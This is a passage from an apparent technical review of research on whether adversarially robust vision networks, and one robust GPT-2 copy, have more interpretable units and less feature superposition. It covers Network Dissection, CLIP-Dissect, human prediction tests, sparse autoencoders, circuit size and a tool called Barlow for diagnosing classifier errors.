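Suppose a unit's marked area adds up to 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 4,000 pixels, and the two overlap on 400. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the score for dogs is 400/4,600, or 0.087. If cats cover 2,500 pixels and overlap with the marked area on 100, the score for cats is 100/3,400, or 0.029. The unit counts as a dog detector, even though 60% of its marked area is not on a dog.

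Network Dissection puts common concepts at a disadvantage because it always marks about 0.5% of the dataset for each unit. Every pixel has a colour label, so if a colour covers 20% of all pixels, a unit whose marked area contains only that colour scores just 0.5/20, or 0.025, and fails the threshold. With eleven colours, the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, which limits a perfect detector to about 0.055. Network Dissection therefore probably misses many colour detectors. The same limit applies to standard and robust networks, but it has a larger effect on whichever network has more colour detectors.

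Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the distinct concepts its units detect. A hundred units that all detect stripes add only one to this count.

### CLIP-Dissect

Marking the pixels of every concept takes a lot of human work. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2022) avoids this work by using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that can score how well a word fits an image. Given a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, CLIP-Dissect records a unit's activation on each image and CLIP's score for each word on that image. It then labels the unit with the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activations.

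Suppose a unit's activations are 9 on a photograph of a beagle in a garden, 8 on a poodle indoors, 1 on an empty lawn and 0 on a red car. CLIP's scores for "dog" are high on the beagle and the poodle, while its scores for "grass" are high on the beagle and the lawn, so "dog" fits the activations better. If dogs and grass always appeared together in the photographs, the two words would fit equally well.

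The word list can be as long as the user likes, but the labels depend on how CLIP matches images to words. The method compares whole images instead of areas within them, so it is worse than Network Dissection at distinguishing a car from its wheels.

### Fewer objects, more colours and textures

Chen and colleagues ran Network Dissection on standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, covering 1,152, 5,808 and 3,904 units respectively. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour detectors, 7% more texture detectors and 28% fewer object detectors than its standard version. In each architecture, between 10% and 15% of the units shifted to colours or textures, and the larger shifts were often in the later layers.

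The percentages for colour sound dramatic partly because colour detectors are rare. The standard ResNet-50 has 127, about 3% of the units tested.

The mix of object detectors also changed. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceiling. The dataset counts sky and ceiling as objects, but a unit could detect many examples of either by responding to a smooth area of a single colour.

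Units in the first layer can be inspected without labels because their weights form small colour images. These images looked smoother in the robust AlexNet than in the standard one, and the edge detectors were more often black and white. When Chen and colleagues added noise to photographs, the robust AlexNet's first layer filtered out most of it, while the standard network's first layer passed it on. Averaged over all layers, the weights were also smoother in the robust versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet than in the standard ones. ResNet-50 was an exception, with a total variation (a measure of roughness) of 19.96 for the robust version and 18.35 for the standard one.

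Training on photographs with scrambled textures can also produce this shift. A ResNet-50 trained this way relied mainly on shape, as robust networks do, and had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard ResNet-50. The shift largely reversed after further training on ordinary photographs.

### Fewer concepts per unit

Chen and colleagues also counted how many concepts each unit responds to, using a much lower threshold of 0.01. Units in the robust AlexNet responded to 22.43 concepts on average, compared with 26.07 in the standard one, and the ResNet-50s showed a similar trend. Units that respond to fewer concepts should be easier to explain, but those in the robust AlexNet still respond to many.

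The low threshold makes this count hard to interpret. Suppose a unit marks 2% of the area of the texture photographs, spread evenly across all textures. If each of the 47 textures covers an equal share of those photographs, the unit scores slightly above 0.01 on every one and counts as responding to all 47. The average could therefore fall by a few concepts because units became less active on texture photographs in general, without becoming more selective.

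Chen and colleagues switched the units off one at a time to find out what they contribute to classification. They used images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and counted how many of the network's answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a unit with a texture label changed almost twice as many answers based on texture as answers based on shape. In the robust AlexNet, the two numbers were about equal.

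Chen and colleagues warn that a single label doesn't fully describe what a unit does. One unit in the robust AlexNet was labelled "banded", with a score of 0.0409, barely above the usual threshold. Switching it off changed 17 answers based on shape and 19 based on texture, and the unit helped the network recognize both knives and bottles. Someone who read only the label would expect the unit to detect stripes and would miss its role in recognizing outlines. The problem also affects standard networks. In the standard AlexNet, a unit labelled "spiralled" responded to car wheels and clocks, and switching it off changed 18 answers based on shape and 22 based on texture.

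### One dog detector instead of fifteen

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found a similar shift with CLIP-Dissect. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, except that they trained one of them to resist L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The robust network reached 83.42% accuracy on clean images and 50.00% under a PGD attack, while the standard network reached 94.29% on clean images. They labelled the units in the last block of layers before the classification step, using the concepts and images from Network Dissection.

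| Units that detect | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2 | 30 |
| Dogs | 15 | 1 |
| Cars | 11 | 3 |
| Cats | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also had fewer units for objects, scenes and parts in general. The two networks had similar kinds of units early in training but diverged after epoch 5. Khan and colleagues report that the pattern held for several trained models, though they show results for only one pair.

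They suggest that small L∞ changes easily disturb the fine patterns that distinguish objects but affect colours less. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network worse at detecting higher-level concepts, which could help explain the lost accuracy.

But a network that classifies 83% of the images correctly must still represent most of the difference between a dog and a car. Its final step adds up 512 units, so it can recognize a dog from a combination of units that each detect something simpler. Someone looking for a dog unit in the robust network will find almost nothing, and has to work out how the units that detect colours and patterns combine.

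The standard network's dog units are easy to name but may not explain much either. They come just before the output, so saying that one detects dogs nearly repeats the network's answer. An engineer who wants to know how either network recognizes a dog would have to look at earlier layers.

### Do units keep their meaning under attack?

A unit's label, such as "parrot", is unreliable if a tiny change to a photograph of something else can activate the unit just as strongly. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, showed that this happens in a standard VGG-16. Its units seemed to have clear meanings on ordinary photographs, but many of the adversarially altered images that activated them most had nothing to do with those meanings.

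To measure the problem, they recorded how the images that activate a unit are distributed over the classes, and gave partial credit for related classes:

$$\mathrm{consis}(n)=\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here p_i is the share of the activating images that belong to class i, and d_ij is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a tree of related words. The constant σ controls how quickly the credit falls with distance. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1. With σ = 2, a unit that responds equally to two kinds of cat two steps apart scores 0.80, and one that responds equally to a cat and a dog four steps apart scores 0.57.

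Dong and colleagues trained an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a mixture of clean images and images altered by the single-step attack. They added a penalty that keeps each altered image's internal representation close to the original's. On clean images, this training hardly changed the consistency of the units in the last convolutional layer. In the ResNet-18, the average was 0.0261 with standard training and 0.0251 with their method. On attacked images, the average fell to 0.0133 with standard training but only to 0.0206 with their method. The benefit was smaller in the VGG-16 and almost absent in the AlexNet. All the scores are far below 1, so even on clean images a typical unit responds to many unrelated classes.

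They also ran Network Dissection on original and attacked images. Adding up their results for the six categories gives the percentage of units that match any concept:

| Network | Original images, standard | Original images, their training | Attacked images, standard | Attacked images, their training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.7 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16 | 62.4 | 64.6 | 13.0 | 40.3 |
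| ResNet-18 | 57.5 | 69.8 | 12.2 | 26.7 |

By this count, the adversarially trained networks were slightly easier to interpret on ordinary images and much easier on attacked ones. In the ResNet-18, though, most of the gain came from texture detectors. On original images, they rose from 12.7% to 21.3% of the units, while object detectors stayed at 33.8%. Under attack, only 6.8% of the units in the adversarially trained ResNet-18 still matched an object, compared with 6.1% in the standard one. The difference was much larger in the VGG-16, where 17.4% of the units in the adversarially trained network still matched an object under attack, compared with 6.4% in the standard one.

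The results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the extra penalty directly rewards units for responding the same way to original and attacked images. Some of the improvement also follows from robustness itself, since most units will keep their labels if an attack can't change the network's activations much. That is useful to someone who relies on a unit's label when an attacker may have altered the input, but it makes little difference to someone who studies the network on ordinary photographs.

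### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Labels show whether a unit matches a concept on a predefined list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a test that needs no such list. They showed participants images that activate a unit and asked them to predict its response to new photographs.

One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared in the middle. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The eighteen examples were ImageNet photographs in one version of the test and feature visualizations in the other.

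The study compared nine networks, including a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty people judged each unit. Every participant completed at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five obvious ones as attention checks. The final analysis used 76,000 responses.

To make the visualizations comparable, they also searched for the best settings for each unit separately, because the usual software settings suit GoogLeNet and can work badly on other networks. The final images had to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The standard ResNet-50 therefore benefited from modern visualization techniques, unlike in the comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, which used no priors.

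Visualizations helped people significantly more with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one. The robust network also did significantly better than every other network in this version of the test except GoogLeNet. The task has a right answer, unlike a rating of how clear an image looks, so this is good evidence that adversarial training makes feature visualization more useful.

Ordinary photographs still helped people far more than visualizations did for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, and the robust ResNet-50 showed no comparable gain. An engineer who has the training images therefore learns more about a unit from the photographs that activate it most than from a visualization, however the network was trained.

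The improvement seems to come mainly from the visualizations, which contain less static when the gradients are cleaner. If adversarial training simply made units easier to understand, photographs should have helped more too. This isn't conclusive, because a simpler unit could be easier to understand but harder to recognize from photographs. For example, if a unit responds to a small patch of blue, its nine photographs may show boats, birds and swimming pools, and the patch may be hard to pick out from everything else in them.

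Zimmermann and colleagues also made the test as easy as they could by taking both new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. When they used slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on image captions, accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance. They didn't repeat this harder test on the robust network, so its advantage may apply only to the images that activate a unit most and least.

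### An automated version of the test

Human experiments on this scale are expensive, and 84 units are a small sample of a network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of examples E. With E⁺ and E⁻ as the strongly and weakly activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ as the two new photographs, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

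$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

The function σ turns the total into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also predicted new results, in which people found the highest-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the lowest-scoring units harder. Across networks, the score correlated at 0.95 with the human averages for visualizations, which ranged from roughly 0.55 to 0.75.

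Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the examples. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks appears to rank below the standard ResNet-50 on the chart of all the networks. This agrees with the human test, in which photographs showed no comparable gain from adversarial training.

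More accurate networks generally scored lower, with a correlation of −0.54. A robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than a standard one, so by this trend it should score higher. Its apparent position suggests that losing accuracy to adversarial training doesn't raise the score in the same way.

### Is a simpler unit more interpretable?

Several of these studies found that adversarial training shifts units from objects towards colours and textures. Whether this makes a network easier to understand depends on the measure used. During ordinary training, units tend to develop in the opposite direction, from simple patterns to objects. Khan and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, where the number of units with a clear label rose during training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, however, the machine interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through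 the data and then declined. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns colours and simple shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex features.

Both groups describe much the same change, though in different networks and datasets. It is an improvement by one measure and a loss by the other. Bau and colleagues, whose view was similar to that of Khan and colleagues, found many texture detectors but few object detectors in networks trained without human labels. They took this as a sign that such training is worse at producing interpretable concepts.

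Human judgements of simple units are also mixed. When Bau and colleagues asked people whether written descriptions fitted the units of a standard AlexNet, the descriptions fitted 59% of units in the first layer and 76% in the last convolutional layer, so simple units aren't always easier to describe. But for the interpretable units in the first layer, where Network Dissection's labels did so badly with human raters, people accepted 82% of human descriptions. Many of these units therefore had a meaning that people could describe but that the method's vocabulary didn't cover.

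This weakness matters for robust networks because adversarial training increases the share of simple units, which the labels describe worst. The vocabulary has hundreds of objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and no entries for a single line or a silhouette. A unit that responds to the outline of a bottle may be labelled "banded" for lack of a closer match. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such patterns and relabelling the existing categories. CLIP-Dissect can accept a longer word list, but the CIFAR-10 study used the vocabulary from Network Dissection, so it has the same gaps.

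Training a network directly to have understandable units may take less computation than adversarial training. *Concept-Monitor* includes a penalty that encourages the units of a layer to cover many different concepts. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, it raised the number of units with a clear label from 106 to 148 and accuracy from 47.5% to 48.3%. In a ResNet-50, however, the number of clearly labelled units fell from 544 to 361. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that a penalty favouring sparse activations improved several automatic measures of interpretability overall. Sparse autoencoders, which leave the original network unchanged, raised the average machine interpretability score in one layer of a standard ResNet-50 from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, but made little difference on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored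 0.912.

Newer human tests could help separate simple units from understandable ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked 377 people to predict where in a new image a feature would be active, and to describe what it represents. The two tasks produced similar rankings of the six vision transformers whose sparse-autoencoder features were tested. The results might differ between tasks in a robust network, where a person could easily describe a unit as "something blue" but fail to predict which of several blue areas activates it.

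## Do robust models pack fewer features into each neuron?

Chen and colleagues counted slightly fewer concepts per unit in a robust AlexNet than in a standard one. One possible reason is that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the layer represents as a direction in its activation space. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference makes neurons hard to interpret, and it may also make the network easier to attack. If interference does help attackers, adversarial training should reduce superposition and so make the network easier to interpret.

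### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each one compresses a list of feature values x into a few hidden dimensions h and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. With three equally important features that are rarely active and only two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Multiplying any two of them gives cos 120°, or −1/2, so

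$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the bias b, the network's reading of the first feature is x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the list exactly. If only the first two features are active, each with a value of 1, their readings fall to 0.5. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, so the network loses little by packing three features into two dimensions.

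An attacker can produce the combinations that rarely occur naturally. Raising the second and third features by 0.2 each lowers the reading of the first by 0.2, even though the first feature hasn't changed. This would be impossible if each feature had its own dimension. The effect grows with the number of overlapping features, much as small pixel changes add up in the panda example. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.02 can shift its reading by 0.02 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.22, eleven times as much as without the overlap.

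Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. Each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. For features of length 1, the sum in the denominator is also the squared length of the reading's gradient. An L2 attacker with budget ε can therefore shift a reading by up to ε/√Dᵢ, which is 1.22ε in the triangle and only ε for a feature with its own dimension.

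Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser (active on fewer inputs), which led the networks to pack in more of them. Under an L2 attack a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition. But eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as long as the input, and they did not pursue the idea further.

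### Objections to the toy-model evidence

This evidence was only correlational. A network that learns more features also has more features for an attacker to exploit, so the number of features could cause the vulnerability whether or not the features overlap.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) helps to answer this objection. In one experiment, small networks compressed the evidence for several classes into a limited number of dimensions, then identified the class with the most evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks represented the classes at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. These networks still had several features to attack, so having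 many features wasn't enough to make them vulnerable.

With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their results on photographs suggest that superposition may explain only part of the vulnerability of ordinary networks. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classification step, then compared the overlaps between classes with how each attack changed the scores of other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

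Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling every weight in a layer would quadruple the measure without changing any predicted class, which is a good reason not to use it on ordinary classifiers. The objection is weaker for the toy networks because they use the same weights to compress the features and to recover them, so doubling the weights would quadruple the recovered values and ruin the reconstruction. The share Dᵢ doesn't depend on scale, and it gave broadly similar results.

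Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and performance. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, and tight packing makes networks vulnerable, the opposite should have happened. Narrow layers probably are more crowded, because information that passes through every layer needs room in each of them. This is uncertain, since two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The comparison also changes the network's depth, which may affect robustness in other ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence against superposition being the main cause of vulnerability than against it being one of several causes.

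### Interventions on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to attack and whether the reverse is also true. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied the chance that a feature was active from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, but dipped clearly where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

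They then trained networks at the same levels of sparsity on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Because both networks in each pair learned from the same features, a difference in the data can't explain the drop.

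The robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, which fits the dip they found for opposite pairs. Adversarial training may also shrink a network's weights, which could explain the drop in features per dimension, because smaller weights lower this measure even if the network still represents every feature.

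Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted how many features disappeared in toy networks, treating a feature as gone if its direction had a length below 0.01. In networks of the same size, adversarial training removed more features than standard training at each of four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. Sparsity here is the chance that a feature is inactive. Elimadi chose this range because networks drop most features at much lower sparsity, however they are trained, and keep all of them at much higher sparsity.

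To find out which features disappear, Elimadi planted 30 strong features in the data, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 faint ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. These imitated the robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level, while standard networks dropped no features at the two highest levels.

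On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to pack, but the chosen feature values almost guarantee that result. At a sparsity of 0.90, a typical input has about three active strong features with values near 5.7, so an attack budget of a tenth of the input's length is close to 1. The faint features never exceed 0.2, so an attacker can erase one or create a false one with about a fifth of the budget. Losing a faint feature also adds very little to the squared error, since a strong feature contributes 900 times as much. In a real classifier, non-robust features can be very useful, and Elimadi's toy networks don't show how many of those adversarial training would remove.

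### What sparse autoencoders can measure

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network takes a layer's activations a, rewrites them as a longer list of feature values z, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + c), \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values:

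$$\lVert a-a'\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The penalty keeps most values in z at zero, so each activation pattern becomes a combination of a few learned directions. Another version, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

A low reconstruction error means that a few directions at a time are enough to describe the layer, but not necessarily that the layer has little superposition. Suppose two layers have 512 neurons each and give every feature its own neuron, so neither has any superposition. If a typical image activates 20 features in one layer and 200 in the other, an autoencoder limited to 32 active features will reconstruct the first layer well and the second badly.

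*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that with a weak penalty, the count of learned features kept growing with the size of the autoencoder, because larger autoencoders split single features into finer ones. With a stronger penalty, the count levelled off but still depended on the settings. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks under identical settings and not treating any count as the true number of features.

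Gorton and Lewis used TopK autoencoders to compare ImageNet ResNet-18s trained at L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They first rescaled the activations, so differences in activation size can't explain the results. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could have lowered the error. But the layers of 512 neurons in the example differ only in how many features an image activates, and that alone changes the error.

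Gorton and Lewis also ran attacked images through their autoencoders. In the last of the four blocks, images altered with PGD activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. They expected an increase like this if attacks work by nudging many overlapping features at once. However, the single-step attack barely changed the number in that block. Attacked images may also produce activations unlike any the autoencoder learned to describe, which could switch on extra features too. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method exists for changing superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only how robustness affects their proxy for it.

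### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues turned the autoencoder's output into a measure that gives less weight to features the network hardly uses. They add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features to get its share pᵢ. The number of effective features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons N gives the level of superposition:

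$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A ψ above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. On toy networks with a known arrangement of features, autoencoder estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights.

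Bereska and colleagues then trained networks adversarially on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and the width of the layers. If adversarial training always reduces superposition, the number of effective features should have fallen everywhere. Instead, the effect depended on how hard the task was for the network:

| Setting | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
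|---|---|
| Two classes | Rose, to as much as twice the standard network's number |
| Three classes | Often rose under weak attacks and fell under strong ones |
| Ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 units, MNIST | Fell, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, MNIST | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
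| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rose to as much as four times the standard network's number |

They call the two outcomes abundance and scarcity. A network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one that already struggles with the task loses features. When they cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. The pattern has exceptions, since some networks with two classes had fewer effective features than similar ones with three.

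These results contradict the simple explanation that networks become robust by giving up superposition. They are weaker evidence that robust networks sometimes have more superposition, because a wide layer trained on an easy task may have fewer effective features than neurons and can then add features without any of them sharing a dimension. The changes relative to the standard network don't show whether features ever outnumbered neurons.

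The ResNet-18 results may differ from those of Gorton and Lewis because the ImageNet networks, which have to separate 1,000 classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten, are much more likely to be short of capacity. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If a layer responded to each image with exactly one of 300 features and used all of them equally often, it would have 300 effective features, but an autoencoder would reconstruct it easily because only one feature would be active at a time. A robust network could use more features over the whole dataset but fewer on each image, which would be consistent with both papers.

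### Circuit size in a language model

A model that uses few features may still connect them in complicated ways. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained seven copies of the released model further on the same billion tokens of web text, one normally and six adversarially. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the attack altered the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. In the main comparison, the attack raised the standard copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36.

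The main test was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Both copies preferred the right name more than 99% of the time, so the comparison is between two models that can do the task.

Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard copy's. The robust copy also had fewer active autoencoder features at the relevant positions in the sentences, 1,196 compared with 1,612. Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different features, so Elimadi trained three for each copy, and the robust copy had fewer active features every time.

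Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, meaning the part of the network that is enough to produce it. The network has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. The method works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the preference for the right name.
2. Keep the edges with the largest estimates at their normal values.
3. Give every other edge the value it has when the names in the sentence are swapped.
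4. Measure how much of the original preference remains.

The result is the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit fully reproduces the preference and 0 if it does no better than the network with every edge replaced:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

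The robust copy has the smaller circuit only when the circuit must be highly faithful. To reach 70% faithfulness, the standard copy needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. They tie at 85%. At 90%, the robust copy needs 1,000 edges and the standard one 4,000, and at 95% the robust copy needs 2,000 and the standard one 16,000. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust copies and in a pair trained on different text. Elimadi concludes that simpler representations don't reliably predict a smaller circuit.

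The large ratios exaggerate the difference. With 2,000 edges, the standard copy reaches 89%, about one point short of the 90% mark, and the next size Elimadi tested was 4,000. The robust copy reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as edges were added, the robust copy would need 8,000 edges and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. The method finds the edges by estimation, so either copy may contain a smaller circuit.

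Even the smaller circuits are far too large for a person to understand at a glance. Elimadi counted edges without asking anyone to explain what they do, so the smaller size could mean that automated analysis needs less computation without making the model any easier for people to understand.

### Easier to understand or less to understand?

A second task in the GPT-2 study suggests that some of the missing features were useful. The model had to complete a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a later year. The score is the total probability it gives to later years minus the total for the rest. Adversarial training lowered this score from 0.671 to 0.442, and the number of active features fell from 563 to 360. The robust copy may have a simpler description here partly because it does the task less well. The task with names couldn't reveal such a loss because both copies scored almost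 perfectly.

The same doubt applies to image classifiers, because robust ones are less accurate on clean photographs, and a network that distinguishes fewer things may need fewer features. If robustness requires giving each feature more room, a wider network can keep more features, which would fit with its losing less accuracy.

Losing features may still be worthwhile for someone who is free to deploy the robust model, especially if the lost features were faint patterns that nobody could have interpreted. Gorton and Lewis did not check whether people could understand the features that remained, so the results from the ImageNet autoencoders don't show how often the loss is worthwhile.

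Having few features per neuron also doesn't make each neuron easy to interpret. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half and lowered accuracy. They think the network stores each feature in several neurons to protect it from dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. A single neuron in such a network may still help represent many features.

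It may be possible to separate features without losing so much accuracy. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a ResNet-18's ordinary features and on the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 66.8% with the ordinary features and 66.2% with the extracted ones. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with the ordinary features and 45.9% with the extracted ones. The extracted features were also more robust to random noise in the images. But these experiments did not test deliberate attacks, and resistance to wrong labels is a different kind of robustness.

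To test whether a robust network has simpler representations or has just learned less, researchers could compare it with a standard network of the same accuracy, such as a smaller one or one stopped early in training. If autoencoders still reconstructed the robust network's activations better, its lower accuracy couldn't be the whole explanation.

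## Can the features of robust models expose spurious correlations?

Some units in a robust network can be useful even if others are hard to understand. If one unit responds to water and another to dog collars, an engineer can run the network on thousands of photographs and get a rough description of each photograph without paying anyone to label them. The engineer can then check whether a different classifier makes more mistakes when the water or the collar is missing.

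Inspecting a robust model's features might reveal a spurious one, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the labelled object, like the bamboo behind a panda. A classifier that relies on bamboo can score well on test photographs from the same source, because they show bamboo too, but it may fail on a panda in a concrete enclosure.

### From errors to a named cause

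Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool called Barlow that uses the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50 to explain the errors of another network. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a class. Collect all the photographs with that label to study the ones the inspected network misses, or all the photographs it assigns to the class to study its false alarms.
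2. Run the robust network on these photographs and record the activation of every unit.
3. Keep the 20 units whose activations give the most information about whether the inspected network was wrong.
4. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts the errors from these units. Each branch ends in a group of photographs, such as those where one unit's activation is low.
5. Pick the group with the highest value of its error rate multiplied by its share of all the errors. A group of three photographs that the network always misclassifies would explain very little.
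6. Show a person the photographs that activate the unit most, heatmaps of where it is active in them, and copies altered to raise its activation further.

The altered copies are the main reason for using a robust network, since the same procedure on a standard network usually adds static.

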